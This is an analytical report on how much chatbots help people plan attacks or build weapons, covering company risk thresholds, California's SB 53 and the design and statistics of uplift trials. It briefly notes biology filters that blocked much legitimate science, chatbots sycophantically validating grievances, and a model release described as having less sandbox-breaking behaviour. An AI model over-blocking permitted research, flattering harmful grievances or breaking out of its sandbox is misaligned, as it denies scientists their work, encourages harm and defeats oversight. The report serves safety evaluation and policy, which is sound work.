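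| Act | Research hours | Practical hours | People who attempt | Completed acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, without a chatbot | 80 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Simple, with a chatbot | 30 | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| Difficult, without a chatbot | 80 | 420 | 20 | 1 |
| Difficult, with a chatbot | 30 | 420 | 22 | 1.1 |

The chatbot saves 50 hours in both cases, which is half the work of the simple act but only a tenth of the work of the difficult one. The number of completed simple acts therefore doubles, while the number of completed difficult acts barely changes. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* makes the related point that automating the steps cyberattackers already find easy has little impact.

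The increase comes entirely from more attempts, each as likely to succeed as before, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls volume uplift. The increase will be smaller if the additional people are less competent, and larger if the chatbot also shortens the practical work, for instance by diagnosing failures in the lab.

The effect would disappear if people had different limits. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people give up within 10 hours and the other 100 would spend a year. Then 100 people attempt the simple act with or without a chatbot. The available-anyway view assumes something like this second population, in which people are either determined or not serious, while the easier-access view assumes that many people fall in between. The size of the effect depends on how many people who intend harm would spend 50 hours but not 100, and nobody has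 measured that.

People also rarely know how much work an act will take. If the research goes quickly, some may begin a difficult act they would otherwise have dismissed, then fail at the practical stage. Attempts would rise faster than completed acts, and each failed attempt would give the authorities another chance to notice. Other people may switch from a crude method to a more harmful one that now looks manageable, which would increase the damage even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

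### Determined people and wrong answers

Hadley's concession about determined people barely weakens his view, because his argument and Fishman's are mainly about everyone else. Determined people also have limited time, and could spend the hours that easier access saves them on practice. The gas figures also suggest that a new obstacle sometimes stops even people with a strong motive, though someone who plots for months is persistent in a different way.

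Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, is more sceptical. He told DW that faster information was unlikely to make attacks more successful, because success depends on many things. He expects many more attacks to involve AI in some way, but does not think AI will necessarily cause a large increase in the total number of attacks. His argument fits the difficult act in the example better than the simple one.

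Mistakes that a beginner fails to notice also count against this view, because they waste effort. In the example, a single error that loses 50 hours cancels all the time saved. Defenders of the view can reply that forum posts and old manuals contain errors too, and that a chatbot's user can report a failure and ask for another suggestion. This reply is persuasive for tasks with quick and harmless feedback, such as work on a boiler with a pressure gauge. It is much less persuasive when a mistake shows up only after weeks of work, or injures the person who made it.

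### Encouragement

Hadley's list of small increments includes two kinds of help. Clearing up a misunderstanding makes a person more able to act, while talking away a doubt makes them more willing. Critics can fairly say that encouragement is not information and should not count as uplift. In the terms of the example, information reduces the hours an act requires, and encouragement raises the hours a person will put in. Either can lead someone who would have given up to make an attempt, so the concern remains even if encouragement isn't called uplift.

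The criminologist Richard Wortley argued that situations can precipitate crimes as well as provide opportunities for them, which Clarke considers one of the most useful additions to the theory. Terrorist groups were encouraging attackers before chatbots existed. Dass describes "virtual planners" in conflict zones who used social media to urge people elsewhere to attack, and says that lone actors now turn to ChatGPT for some of that support. Klempner cites a study of lone actors in which 52.9% were socially isolated, and suggests that a chatbot can take the place of a partner or mentor.

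The evidence that encouragement from a chatbot causes violence is thin. Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle in 2021, had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about his plan to kill the Queen. But GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also notes his mental health problems. Emily Klein, an analyst at the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, told DW that chatbots can validate grievances almost sycophantically, but that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI causing more people to become terrorists.

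## The view that scarce expertise is what deserves concern

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capabilities for which the company requires special safeguards before it releases a model. The list covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It has no category for shootings or bombings, although these are far more common than biological attacks. OpenAI deliberately set a high bar, defining severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

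This choice fits a third view, that chatbot help is worrying when it can replace rare training. People who hold this view can accept that a chatbot saves the reader of a public manual much effort. They think a much smaller gain in a skill almost nobody has could be far more dangerous.

### Few people, large harm

The argument starts from the size of the harm. Suppose a crude attack kills five people on average and a biological attack kills 10,000. A chatbot would have to enable 2,000 crude attacks to cause as many deaths as enabling one biological attack. Even a 1% chance of one biological attack carries the same expected deaths as 20 crude attacks.

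The argument also relies on how few people have the expertise. Almost any adult could carry out a crude attack, so a chatbot can't add much to the number who can. Very few people could make a dangerous pathogen, so a tool that taught a few hundred more might multiply that number.

Scarcity matters because it leaves more room for the number of people with a skill to grow. Supporters sometimes conclude that it makes each additional person count for more, which isn't quite right, because one more person can do the same damage whether a hundred others have the skill or a hundred thousand. The way people now acquire rare skills probably matters too. Someone with a doctorate in microbiology has spent years among colleagues who might notice alarming behaviour, and usually has a career to lose. Someone who learned the same things from a chatbot in order to hurt people would face neither restraint.

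How rare a skill is doesn't always match how much harm it can cause. The September 11 attackers needed flight training but no rare scientific skill, and they killed nearly 3,000 people. Restoring a Renaissance altarpiece takes years of training, but nobody worries about a chatbot that teaches it. The view therefore makes sense only for rare skills that could be used to cause very large harm.

### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

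In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) separated two effects that AI might have on biological weapons. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, might lower barriers, letting more people do what only a few can do now. Biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to help design proteins or other agents, might raise the ceiling of harm, the worst that even the most skilled group could do. The effects could also combine if chatbots helped people use design tools that they can't operate today.

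Biological weapons capable of greater harm could tempt governments as well as terrorists. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Sandbrink feared that better design would make such weapons predictable enough for a state to want them. But he called most of these risks speculative and asked for careful studies of how much AI adds to what people can already do with the internet.

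Design tools have since multiplied. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. General-purpose models are now also used for specialist work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as the company's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. The two differ in which questions they answer and who may use them. Sandbrink's two effects are still worth separating, but they no longer match two kinds of software as neatly.

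The table compares common information, such as the public manual, with scarce expertise.

| | Common information | Scarce expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A search engine, books and some patience | Years of training, or a specialist willing to help |
| Limiting factor | Finding, sorting and understanding sources without giving up | Practical skill, diagnosing failures, materials and equipment |
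| Size of harm | Usually a few deaths at most, occasionally many | Possibly thousands of deaths or more |
| Who gains | People who would otherwise have lost patience | People with some training who lack a particular skill |
| How uplift shows up | More attempts, and quicker or better plans | A few people completing something that almost nobody like them could do before |

A trial with a hundred participants can detect a general improvement in written plans, but it will probably miss a change that lets one more person in a thousand complete a rare task.

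### Rare skills built on public papers

Secrecy is a fairly good test for separating scarce expertise from common information about nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, notes that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. The test works badly for biology, where scientists publish their methods in journals.

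Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had plenty of information, and its lead scientist, Seiichi Endo, held a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink reports that Endo failed at an important laboratory procedure although he had the protocols for it, and that he may have misunderstood a basic fact about one of the agents. Sandbrink thinks an AI laboratory assistant might have helped him find his mistakes. Nobody can test that, and the cult's programme also failed for other reasons. But the case shows that a trained person can have the right documents and still lack the competence to use them.

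Kenney thought that texts spread practical know-how badly. Sandbrink's account gives more cause for concern because it divides tacit knowledge into several kinds, some of which a machine may be able to teach. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, like the muscle memory of using a pipette, and a chatbot may barely affect it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that specialists could explain but rarely write down. "Communal" tacit knowledge comes from combining several fields, which usually takes a team. A chatbot that answers questions across many disciplines might supply some of the unwritten adjustments and some of the team's combined knowledge. How much it supplies is an open question, and the largest hands-on trial so far found no significant difference in how many novices finished their laboratory work.

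The main difference is how much work it takes to learn to do what a text describes. The tenant with the boiler needs a weekend, whereas a difficult laboratory technique takes years of practice, ruined materials and advice from people who have done it before. A chatbot that reduced five years to one would greatly increase the number of people able to use what scientists have already published, without revealing any secrets.

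This makes the third view similar to the second. Both hold that making public information easier to use increases capability, but they disagree about which reductions in effort are large and dangerous enough to justify restrictions. The difference between common information and scarce expertise is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to decide where to draw the line.

### How companies draw the line

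OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It compares this assistance with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", before ChatGPT existed, and defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It rates capability "Critical" if the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. High broadly corresponds to Sandbrink's lower barriers and Critical to his higher ceiling. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and says it will halt development of a Critical one until it has specified adequate safeguards.

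The framework also requires the danger to be "net new". An outcome can qualify without involving new information if existing tools could not produce it at the same scale, for the same cost or for the same kind of attacker. OpenAI thus accepts that making something cheaper can be dangerous if the result is severe enough.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is more explicit about public sources. Its lowest tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". The examples even include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The middle tier repeats the definition of High. OpenAI illustrates it with detailed information that is "difficult for a non-specialist to obtain via open internet or manuals" and lets the user troubleshoot successfully. The word "difficult" makes this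 a test of effort and skill, since information need not be secret to be hard for a non-specialist to obtain.

What counts as meaningful help remains vague. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. OpenAI has handled this uncertainty cautiously. In *ChatGPT agent*, its safety report for a model that can carry out tasks by itself, the company treated the model as High while admitting that it had no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices.

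The tests that inform these decisions mostly measure what a model knows. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of one set of questions about biological risk and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%, although the two models have the same weights. Infobae reports that OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate knowledge that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% by this method, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability. The company rated the model High, which is below Critical, and restricted access to organisations it approves. The score does not measure how many novices could use the answers.

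OpenAI's definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes a similar division. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on the policy, a model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". An earlier version of the policy used almost the same description of the user but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

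Anthropic's 2026 findings fall between the two thresholds. According to the notes, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and that Anthropic still introduced protections for both models. It argues that gaps in measurement bias such decisions towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. These seem sensible when the evidence is as hard to interpret as it was for the next model.

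Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by giving teams with relevant expertise two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, including a tendency to overrate how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but complained that Anthropic should explain what result would have counted as crossing it.

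The time savings are estimates by graders and participants, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams who worked unaided. They still suggest that a model can greatly speed up expert work without supplying expert judgement. If the teams used all 16 hours (two working days), the graders' figure implies the model made them about seven times faster.

Amazon and Google also build their rules around non-experts and serious weapons. Gupta and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon, found that the frameworks of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic largely share three requirements. The user must be a non-expert, the help must enable someone to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the model must give expert-level instruction that produces a material gain. Their own trial used only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and plans crossed the threshold only for radiological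 weapons.

### Restrictions by subject

Companies cannot observe whether an answer makes a user more competent, so in daily use they restrict whole subjects. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable, the widely available version, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Sandbrink had already asked in 2023 whether powerful AI laboratory assistants should require some form of user authentication.

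Such filters inevitably also stop legitimate scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 then produced about 40% fewer blocks than version 5.1. Much of the blocked material must have been in ordinary textbooks. Blocking it makes sense only if the danger comes from what the model helps a user do with public knowledge.

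### What California's law leaves out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with it. Under the framework, a risk is severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act excludes risks from information a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

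The exclusion reasonably protects developers from liability for repeating what an encyclopedia says. It is harder to apply when a model combines ten public papers, adapts the result to the user's equipment and explains why an attempt failed. No website contains that answer, even though each fact in it may be public. If "substantially similar form" refers to the individual facts, the exclusion covers the kind of help that OpenAI places in its middle tier. If it refers to the whole answer, the exclusion covers little beyond recitation and close paraphrase. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, because a rule against catastrophic risk would achieve little if it ignored help in turning published science into practical skill.

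### The attacks that actually happen

All these thresholds exclude most terrorist attacks, which use guns and bombs. A shooting that killed 20 people would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the 50 deaths in its legal framework and the 100 casualties in Gupta and colleagues' scenarios.

Defenders of the thresholds can answer that past deaths are a poor guide to rare catastrophes, since a disaster that happens once a century will be missing from most decades. They can also say that uplift means the difference chatbots make, so if chatbots add almost nothing to crude attacks, the number of people those attacks kill is no reason to restrict chatbots. The first answer is sound, but the second holds only if crude attacks are already as easy as they can be, which proponents of the easier-access view dispute. If many people would spend 50 hours on a plan but not 100, chatbots that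 reduced the time needed could lead to many more crude attacks, and a company that tests only for biological and cyber risks would miss them.

In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) found that none of the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk area. OpenAI mentions terrorists only as possible users of chemical, biological and similar weapons. The European Union's code of practice for AI models doesn't list terrorism as a separate category either. Heath, who runs an AI safety start-up and tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, wants regular exercises on terrorist misuse and a system for sharing intelligence about it.

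The companies' usage policies forbid terrorist use, and Heath notes that OpenAI and Anthropic include extremism in some of their safety tests. OpenAI also says that its safeguards address many harms below its threshold for severe harm. But testing whether a chatbot refuses a request does not measure how much better a person would plan an ordinary attack with it than with a search engine, and the frameworks do not require companies to measure this.

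In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, a researcher named Juelich urges governments and companies to concentrate on the "operational middle ground", where AI helps extremist groups with routine problems. But chatbots also give everyone else routine help with travel, translation and scheduling. If filters for a specialised field like biology caused enough false alarms for Anthropic to cut its blocks by 85%, filters for ordinary planning would probably cause far more. The risk of false alarms is a good reason not to apply the same restrictions to common attacks, but it doesn't justify failing to measure how much chatbots help with them.

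### Novices, experts and people in between

High and CB-1 both depend on what people with basic technical training can do. Some critics think these are the wrong people to focus on. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so experts should benefit from a better model well before novices do. The study of cybercriminals found a similar pattern with coding assistants. By the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for years.

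Trained people have also been behind serious attempts. Endo is one example, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* names both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors as possible misusers. The company's thresholds may still miss an expert who becomes much faster at making a known weapon, because the Critical level covers experts who develop something new, while the lowest tier of the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes models that lower barriers to experts.

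The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass death, in a country with 100 million novices and 100,000 experts. On average, 100 novices and a tenth of an expert would have that intent. If a chatbot raises each of those novices' chance of success from zero to 0.01%, it adds 0.01 expected attacks. Raising an expert's chance from 1% to 11% adds the same amount. With these invented numbers, the expert's gain must be more than 1,000 times the novice's for experts to add more risk. That is possible for a task at which novices almost always fail, but nobody has measured the gain for either group well enough to say.

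Dividing people into novices and experts may also overlook the most relevant group, trained scientists working outside their own field. Endo was a virologist trying to work with bacteria. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist for biological weapons, Sandbrink notes, was a microbiologist who specialised in food production. A chatbot seems well suited to supplying the specific knowledge that both men lacked, but trials that recruit only novices cannot measure its effect on people like them. Endo's doctorate would have disqualified him from the biological scenarios that Gupta and colleagues ran.

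## What a chatbot should be compared with, and how uplift is measured

Suppose specialists grade a chatbot's answers to 200 questions about a dangerous subject and find 160 correct. That score doesn't help decide between the three views. People who think the information was already available will ask how many of the 160 answers a search engine would have found. Those who worry about easier access will ask whether the answers helped beginners plan better, and those who worry about scarce expertise will ask whether anyone could then do the work. Answering these questions takes different kinds of study, and the result of any study also depends on what the comparison group may use, how long people have and how many take part.

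### What each kind of study can show

The first four designs in the table are ordered from the weakest evidence of uplift to the strongest. Studies of real use are not part of this ranking because they are the only ones about people who mean harm, but they rarely include a comparison.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grading a model's answers | Whether the model can produce correct answers | The baseline and the user |
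| Grading answers against search results | Whether the answers add anything to public pages | Whether a person would find, understand or use either |
| Planning trial | Whether access to a chatbot changes the plans people write | Whether the plans would work |
| Hands-on trial | Whether access changes what people complete | Intent, secrecy and often the purchase of materials |
| Study of real use | What people with harmful aims did with a chatbot | What they would have done without it |

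Grading answers takes little effort, and a developer can repeat it for every new model. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that a score of 60% on a benchmark is hard to interpret by itself. Under the standard, developers who leave out a human comparison should therefore explain why and offer another reference point. Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that gets most answers wrong probably can't teach a beginner much, while a model that gets them right may still fail to help.

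Tech Against Terrorism compares chatbot answers with search results, which adds a baseline but still involves no human participants. The result depends heavily on how well the tester searches. If the tester uses the best page on the web, the test will understate how much the chatbot helps a beginner who would never have found that page. If the tester reads only the first few results, the test will overstate how much the chatbot helps a patient reader.

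Planning trials have human participants. In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues asked specialists to estimate each plan's chance of success, but nobody carried out the plans. The accuracy of the scores therefore depends on how well the specialists could predict from a written plan where a beginner would go wrong.

A hands-on trial observes what people can do with a chatbot instead of predicting it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Half had chatbots and the internet, and half had only the internet. This comes much closer to testing whether a chatbot would help a novice make a virus, but the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately. Someone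 working alone and in secret would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project.

Chat logs and court files can show the secrecy and intent behind an attack, but nobody can rerun the attack without the chatbot. As a partial remedy, a practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, in a study led by the research institute RAND, suggested using the staged releases common among companies to compare people who got a product early with similar people who got it later. This would work well for studying programmers or office workers, but attacks are so rare that a staged release would probably produce none to compare.

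Stronger designs also test fewer routes to a harmful outcome. A hands-on trial tests one or two well, whereas a benchmark can cover a hundred, though badly. Another interviewee warned that researchers studying misuse have to pick one route, and that finding no uplift on it doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs.

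### Which baseline fits which decision

In the studies the practitioners described, control groups ranged from people with basic internet search to people who could consult human experts. The right control group depends on the decision the result is meant to inform.

In a made-up example, 10% of beginners complete a task with an ordinary search engine, 14% with a search engine that adds AI-written summaries, 17% with a free open-weight model, and 18% with a new chatbot. The new chatbot's uplift is 8, 4 or 1 percentage points, depending on which of the other tools it is compared with.

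A company deciding whether to release the chatbot can reasonably look at the one point, because people will have the free model either way. A government that wants to know how much chatbots in general have changed what beginners can do needs the eight points. Confusing the two is easy and can be dangerous, because if each new model adds one point to the last, every release looks harmless next to its predecessor, even though eight releases add eight points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls this a "ratcheting" effect, and one of the RAND interviewees compared it to boiling a frog.

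A fixed baseline keeps the standard of comparison from rising with each new chatbot. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Researchers can't fully recreate it because the web and search engines have changed, so the best available substitute is today's internet without AI. The 2021 baseline is right for measuring the total effect of chatbots and for comparing present abilities with records of attacks from before 2022. It also suits California's SB 53, whose exclusion for public information applies to information from sources other than AI models. It is the wrong baseline for predicting what would happen if a single company withdrew its chatbot.

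### When search engines write summaries

Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their links, so it takes considerable effort to keep AI away from an "internet only" control group. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues lent participants Chromebooks and used firewalls to block chatbot websites and the AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post questions.

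Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them did not change any of the trial's conclusions, but others may have used AI without reporting it. The control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, as one of the RAND interviewees remarked, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot.

The practitioners proposed several precautions, including monitoring and an "amnesty" at the end of the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Bonuses for good results make participants try harder, as a real attacker presumably would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

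Even limited AI use in the control group can substantially reduce the measured uplift. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. If a fifth of the control group gets the full benefit of AI through summaries in search results, 6% of that group will succeed. The measured uplift then falls from five percentage points to four, and the trial needs about two thirds more participants to detect it reliably.

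Researchers who allow AI summaries in the control group's search results instead measure what a chatbot adds to search as it now works. For many decisions, this is the better measure. But the measured uplift will tend to shrink as search engines improve, even if beginners become more capable every year. A fall in uplift between a 2023 trial and a 2026 trial might mean that chatbots have become less useful, or that search engines now provide the same help. Only a study with two control groups, one with AI summaries and one without, could distinguish between these explanations.

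### Time and participants

The time allowed can favour either group. A short study may end while the control group is still sorting through search results. A longer study gives that group time to catch up, but it also gives chatbot users time to learn from failed attempts. Participants in the laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that company documents often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned something in detail.

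*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that when a test compares a model's own score with human scores, people who have little reason to try will produce an artificially low baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is. In a randomised trial, both groups may be equally unmotivated, so the effect on uplift is harder to predict.

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they recruit students and professionals and hope the results carry over. Hong and colleagues accepted anyone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants were studying or had studied a biological science. Gupta and colleagues required some relevant education in most of their scenarios. If uplift is largest among people who know enough to ask useful questions but not enough to manage alone, a trial that recruits only complete beginners may miss it.

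### Skill with chatbots, and guardrails

People also vary in how well they use chatbots. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. The laboratory trial tried to reduce these differences by giving everyone a four-hour course on using chatbots before the researchers assigned them to groups. Four hours is enough to learn a chatbot's main features, but not to gain the skill that comes from years of daily use.

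A trial of people's present skill therefore measures how much a model helps them at that skill level, whereas regulators often ask how much it will help once people have learned to use it. Another interviewee said that discussions of safety often conflate the two. If users are getting better at using models each year, a result from 2025 probably understates how much the same model could help them now.

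Testing a model with its guardrails off measures roughly what it could contribute if someone defeated them, or if it were an open-weight model that users could alter, while testing with them on measures what the product contributes. The models in the laboratory trial ran without the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND trial in which the models did refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it to measure how much AI helps less skilled people with cyberattacks, and 157 people took part. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial's estimate of uplift therefore includes the delay that refusals caused.

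Guardrails can also change during a study. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that nominally the same model had begun to refuse more often while the team was preparing its experiment. Companies also improve models without announcing it. In the laboratory trial the change was visible, because participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when the companies released them, late in the eight weeks. If everyone in the chatbot group gets an update at the same time, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result applies to a mix of models that nobody will use again.

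### Grades and outcomes

Participants always know whether they have a chatbot. Those who have one may try harder because they expect to succeed, or check less because they trust it. Researchers can't prevent this, but they can keep graders from knowing who had a chatbot. Gupta and colleagues hid each participant's group from the specialists who graded the plans, and called in another grader whenever two scores for the same plan differed widely. A grader may still recognise a chatbot's prose. This was less of a risk in the laboratory trial, because two couriers shuffled the samples from both groups together and most of the measuring was done by instruments.

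The choice of outcome can matter as much as the grading. Accuracy and completeness are natural scores for a written plan, but chatbots are good at producing text that seems complete. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cautions that fluent or wordy output can raise scores without any gain in ability. Averaging makes the problem worse, because a plan with nine correct steps and one fatal mistake may score 90% for accuracy, although anyone who followed it would fail.

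Speed has a different weakness as a measure. In the RAND cyber trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, although the difference was not statistically significant. That figure covers only people who finished, and random assignment doesn't make the finishers in the two groups comparable. If AI helped some slower people finish, their times would raise the AI group's average time and hide part of the benefit. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating time to completion across everyone in each group, including people who never finished.

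Completing the task is the outcome closest to actual harm, but measuring it is only informative if the task is suitably difficult. Nearly everyone in the cyber trial failed the harder challenges, with or without AI, so those results can't distinguish a useless chatbot from one that got people halfway. The laboratory trial had the same problem, but it also counted the steps people completed, and by that measure the chatbots looked more helpful than they did in the final results. Partial progress matters if people can later finish the task, but hardly at all if the last step stops everyone.

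### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. Under those two conventions, the size of each group is approximately:

**people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the success rate without a chatbot and p₂ the rate with one, and 7.85 comes from the two conventions. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the sum in brackets is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 55, and multiplying by 7.85 gives 432 people per group. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 435 per group, or 870 in total. A common correction for small counts raises the group size to 474.

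The more exact version gives these sizes for other effects:

| Success without a chatbot | Success with a chatbot | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,800 |

Every row except the last shows a doubling of the success rate. When success is rarer, a trial needs more people to detect the same relative uplift. Trials are therefore least able to measure a chatbot's help with the tasks that proponents of the scarce-expertise view fear most, because few people succeed at them. The 16 studies that RAND's interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups and a baseline success rate of 5%, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the chatbot raises the success rate to about 24%.

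The laboratory trial was carefully planned but had low statistical power because far fewer participants succeeded than its researchers expected. They expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core sequence of tasks, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of the control group and 5.2% of the chatbot group succeeded. Using the control group's actual rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which at rates this low is nearly a doubling of the success rate. The trial would therefore have missed an effect of that size almost two times in three.

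*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter standard for new claims about AI, accepting a false alarm only once in 200 trials. That would raise the number of people needed per group from 435 to about 740. The reason for the stricter standard is sound, because a young field can easily build on early results that later prove false. But with a fixed budget, a stricter standard also means more missed effects, and for dangerous capabilities a missed effect may do more damage than a false alarm.

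Romero-Severson and colleagues took almost the opposite position after their pilot at Los Alamos. They argued that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. In their view, regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Observation is the better way to discover problems nobody thought to test for. But somebody has to decide whether a model meets a threshold such as OpenAI's High, and a detailed description of ten people is a weak basis for doing so.

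### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference at least as large. When a trial finds no significant difference, the chatbot may have had no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps distinguish these possibilities. In the laboratory trial, the success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial is decent evidence against a fivefold increase but provides very little evidence for or against a doubling.

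To claim "no difference", researchers have to state in advance the smallest gain that would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly requires developers to report what evidence would have changed their conclusion. The required sample size rises steeply as the gain to be ruled out gets smaller. If 5% of people succeed with or without the chatbot, ruling out a gain of one percentage point takes about 5,900 people per group, at 80% power and a one-sided 5% error rate.

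Gupta and colleagues required their minimum gain to appear both in plans written from scratch and in plans that people revised with the model's help. They also tightened the significance test because they were checking many scores at once. These rules are sensible defences against false alarms, but under them "no material uplift" means only that the gain did not pass every test, so a subject with that result may still show some uplift.

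Small trials can also overstate uplift. If a chatbot really raises success from 5% to 10%, a trial with 55 people per group will find a statistically significant gain only if chance inflates the difference to at least 10 percentage points, twice its true size. The trials that make headlines are therefore the ones that overestimated the effect. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, effects in the social and behavioural sciences typically shrink by more than half when other researchers repeat a study. A striking gain in one small uplift trial is best treated as similarly inflated until somebody repeats the trial.

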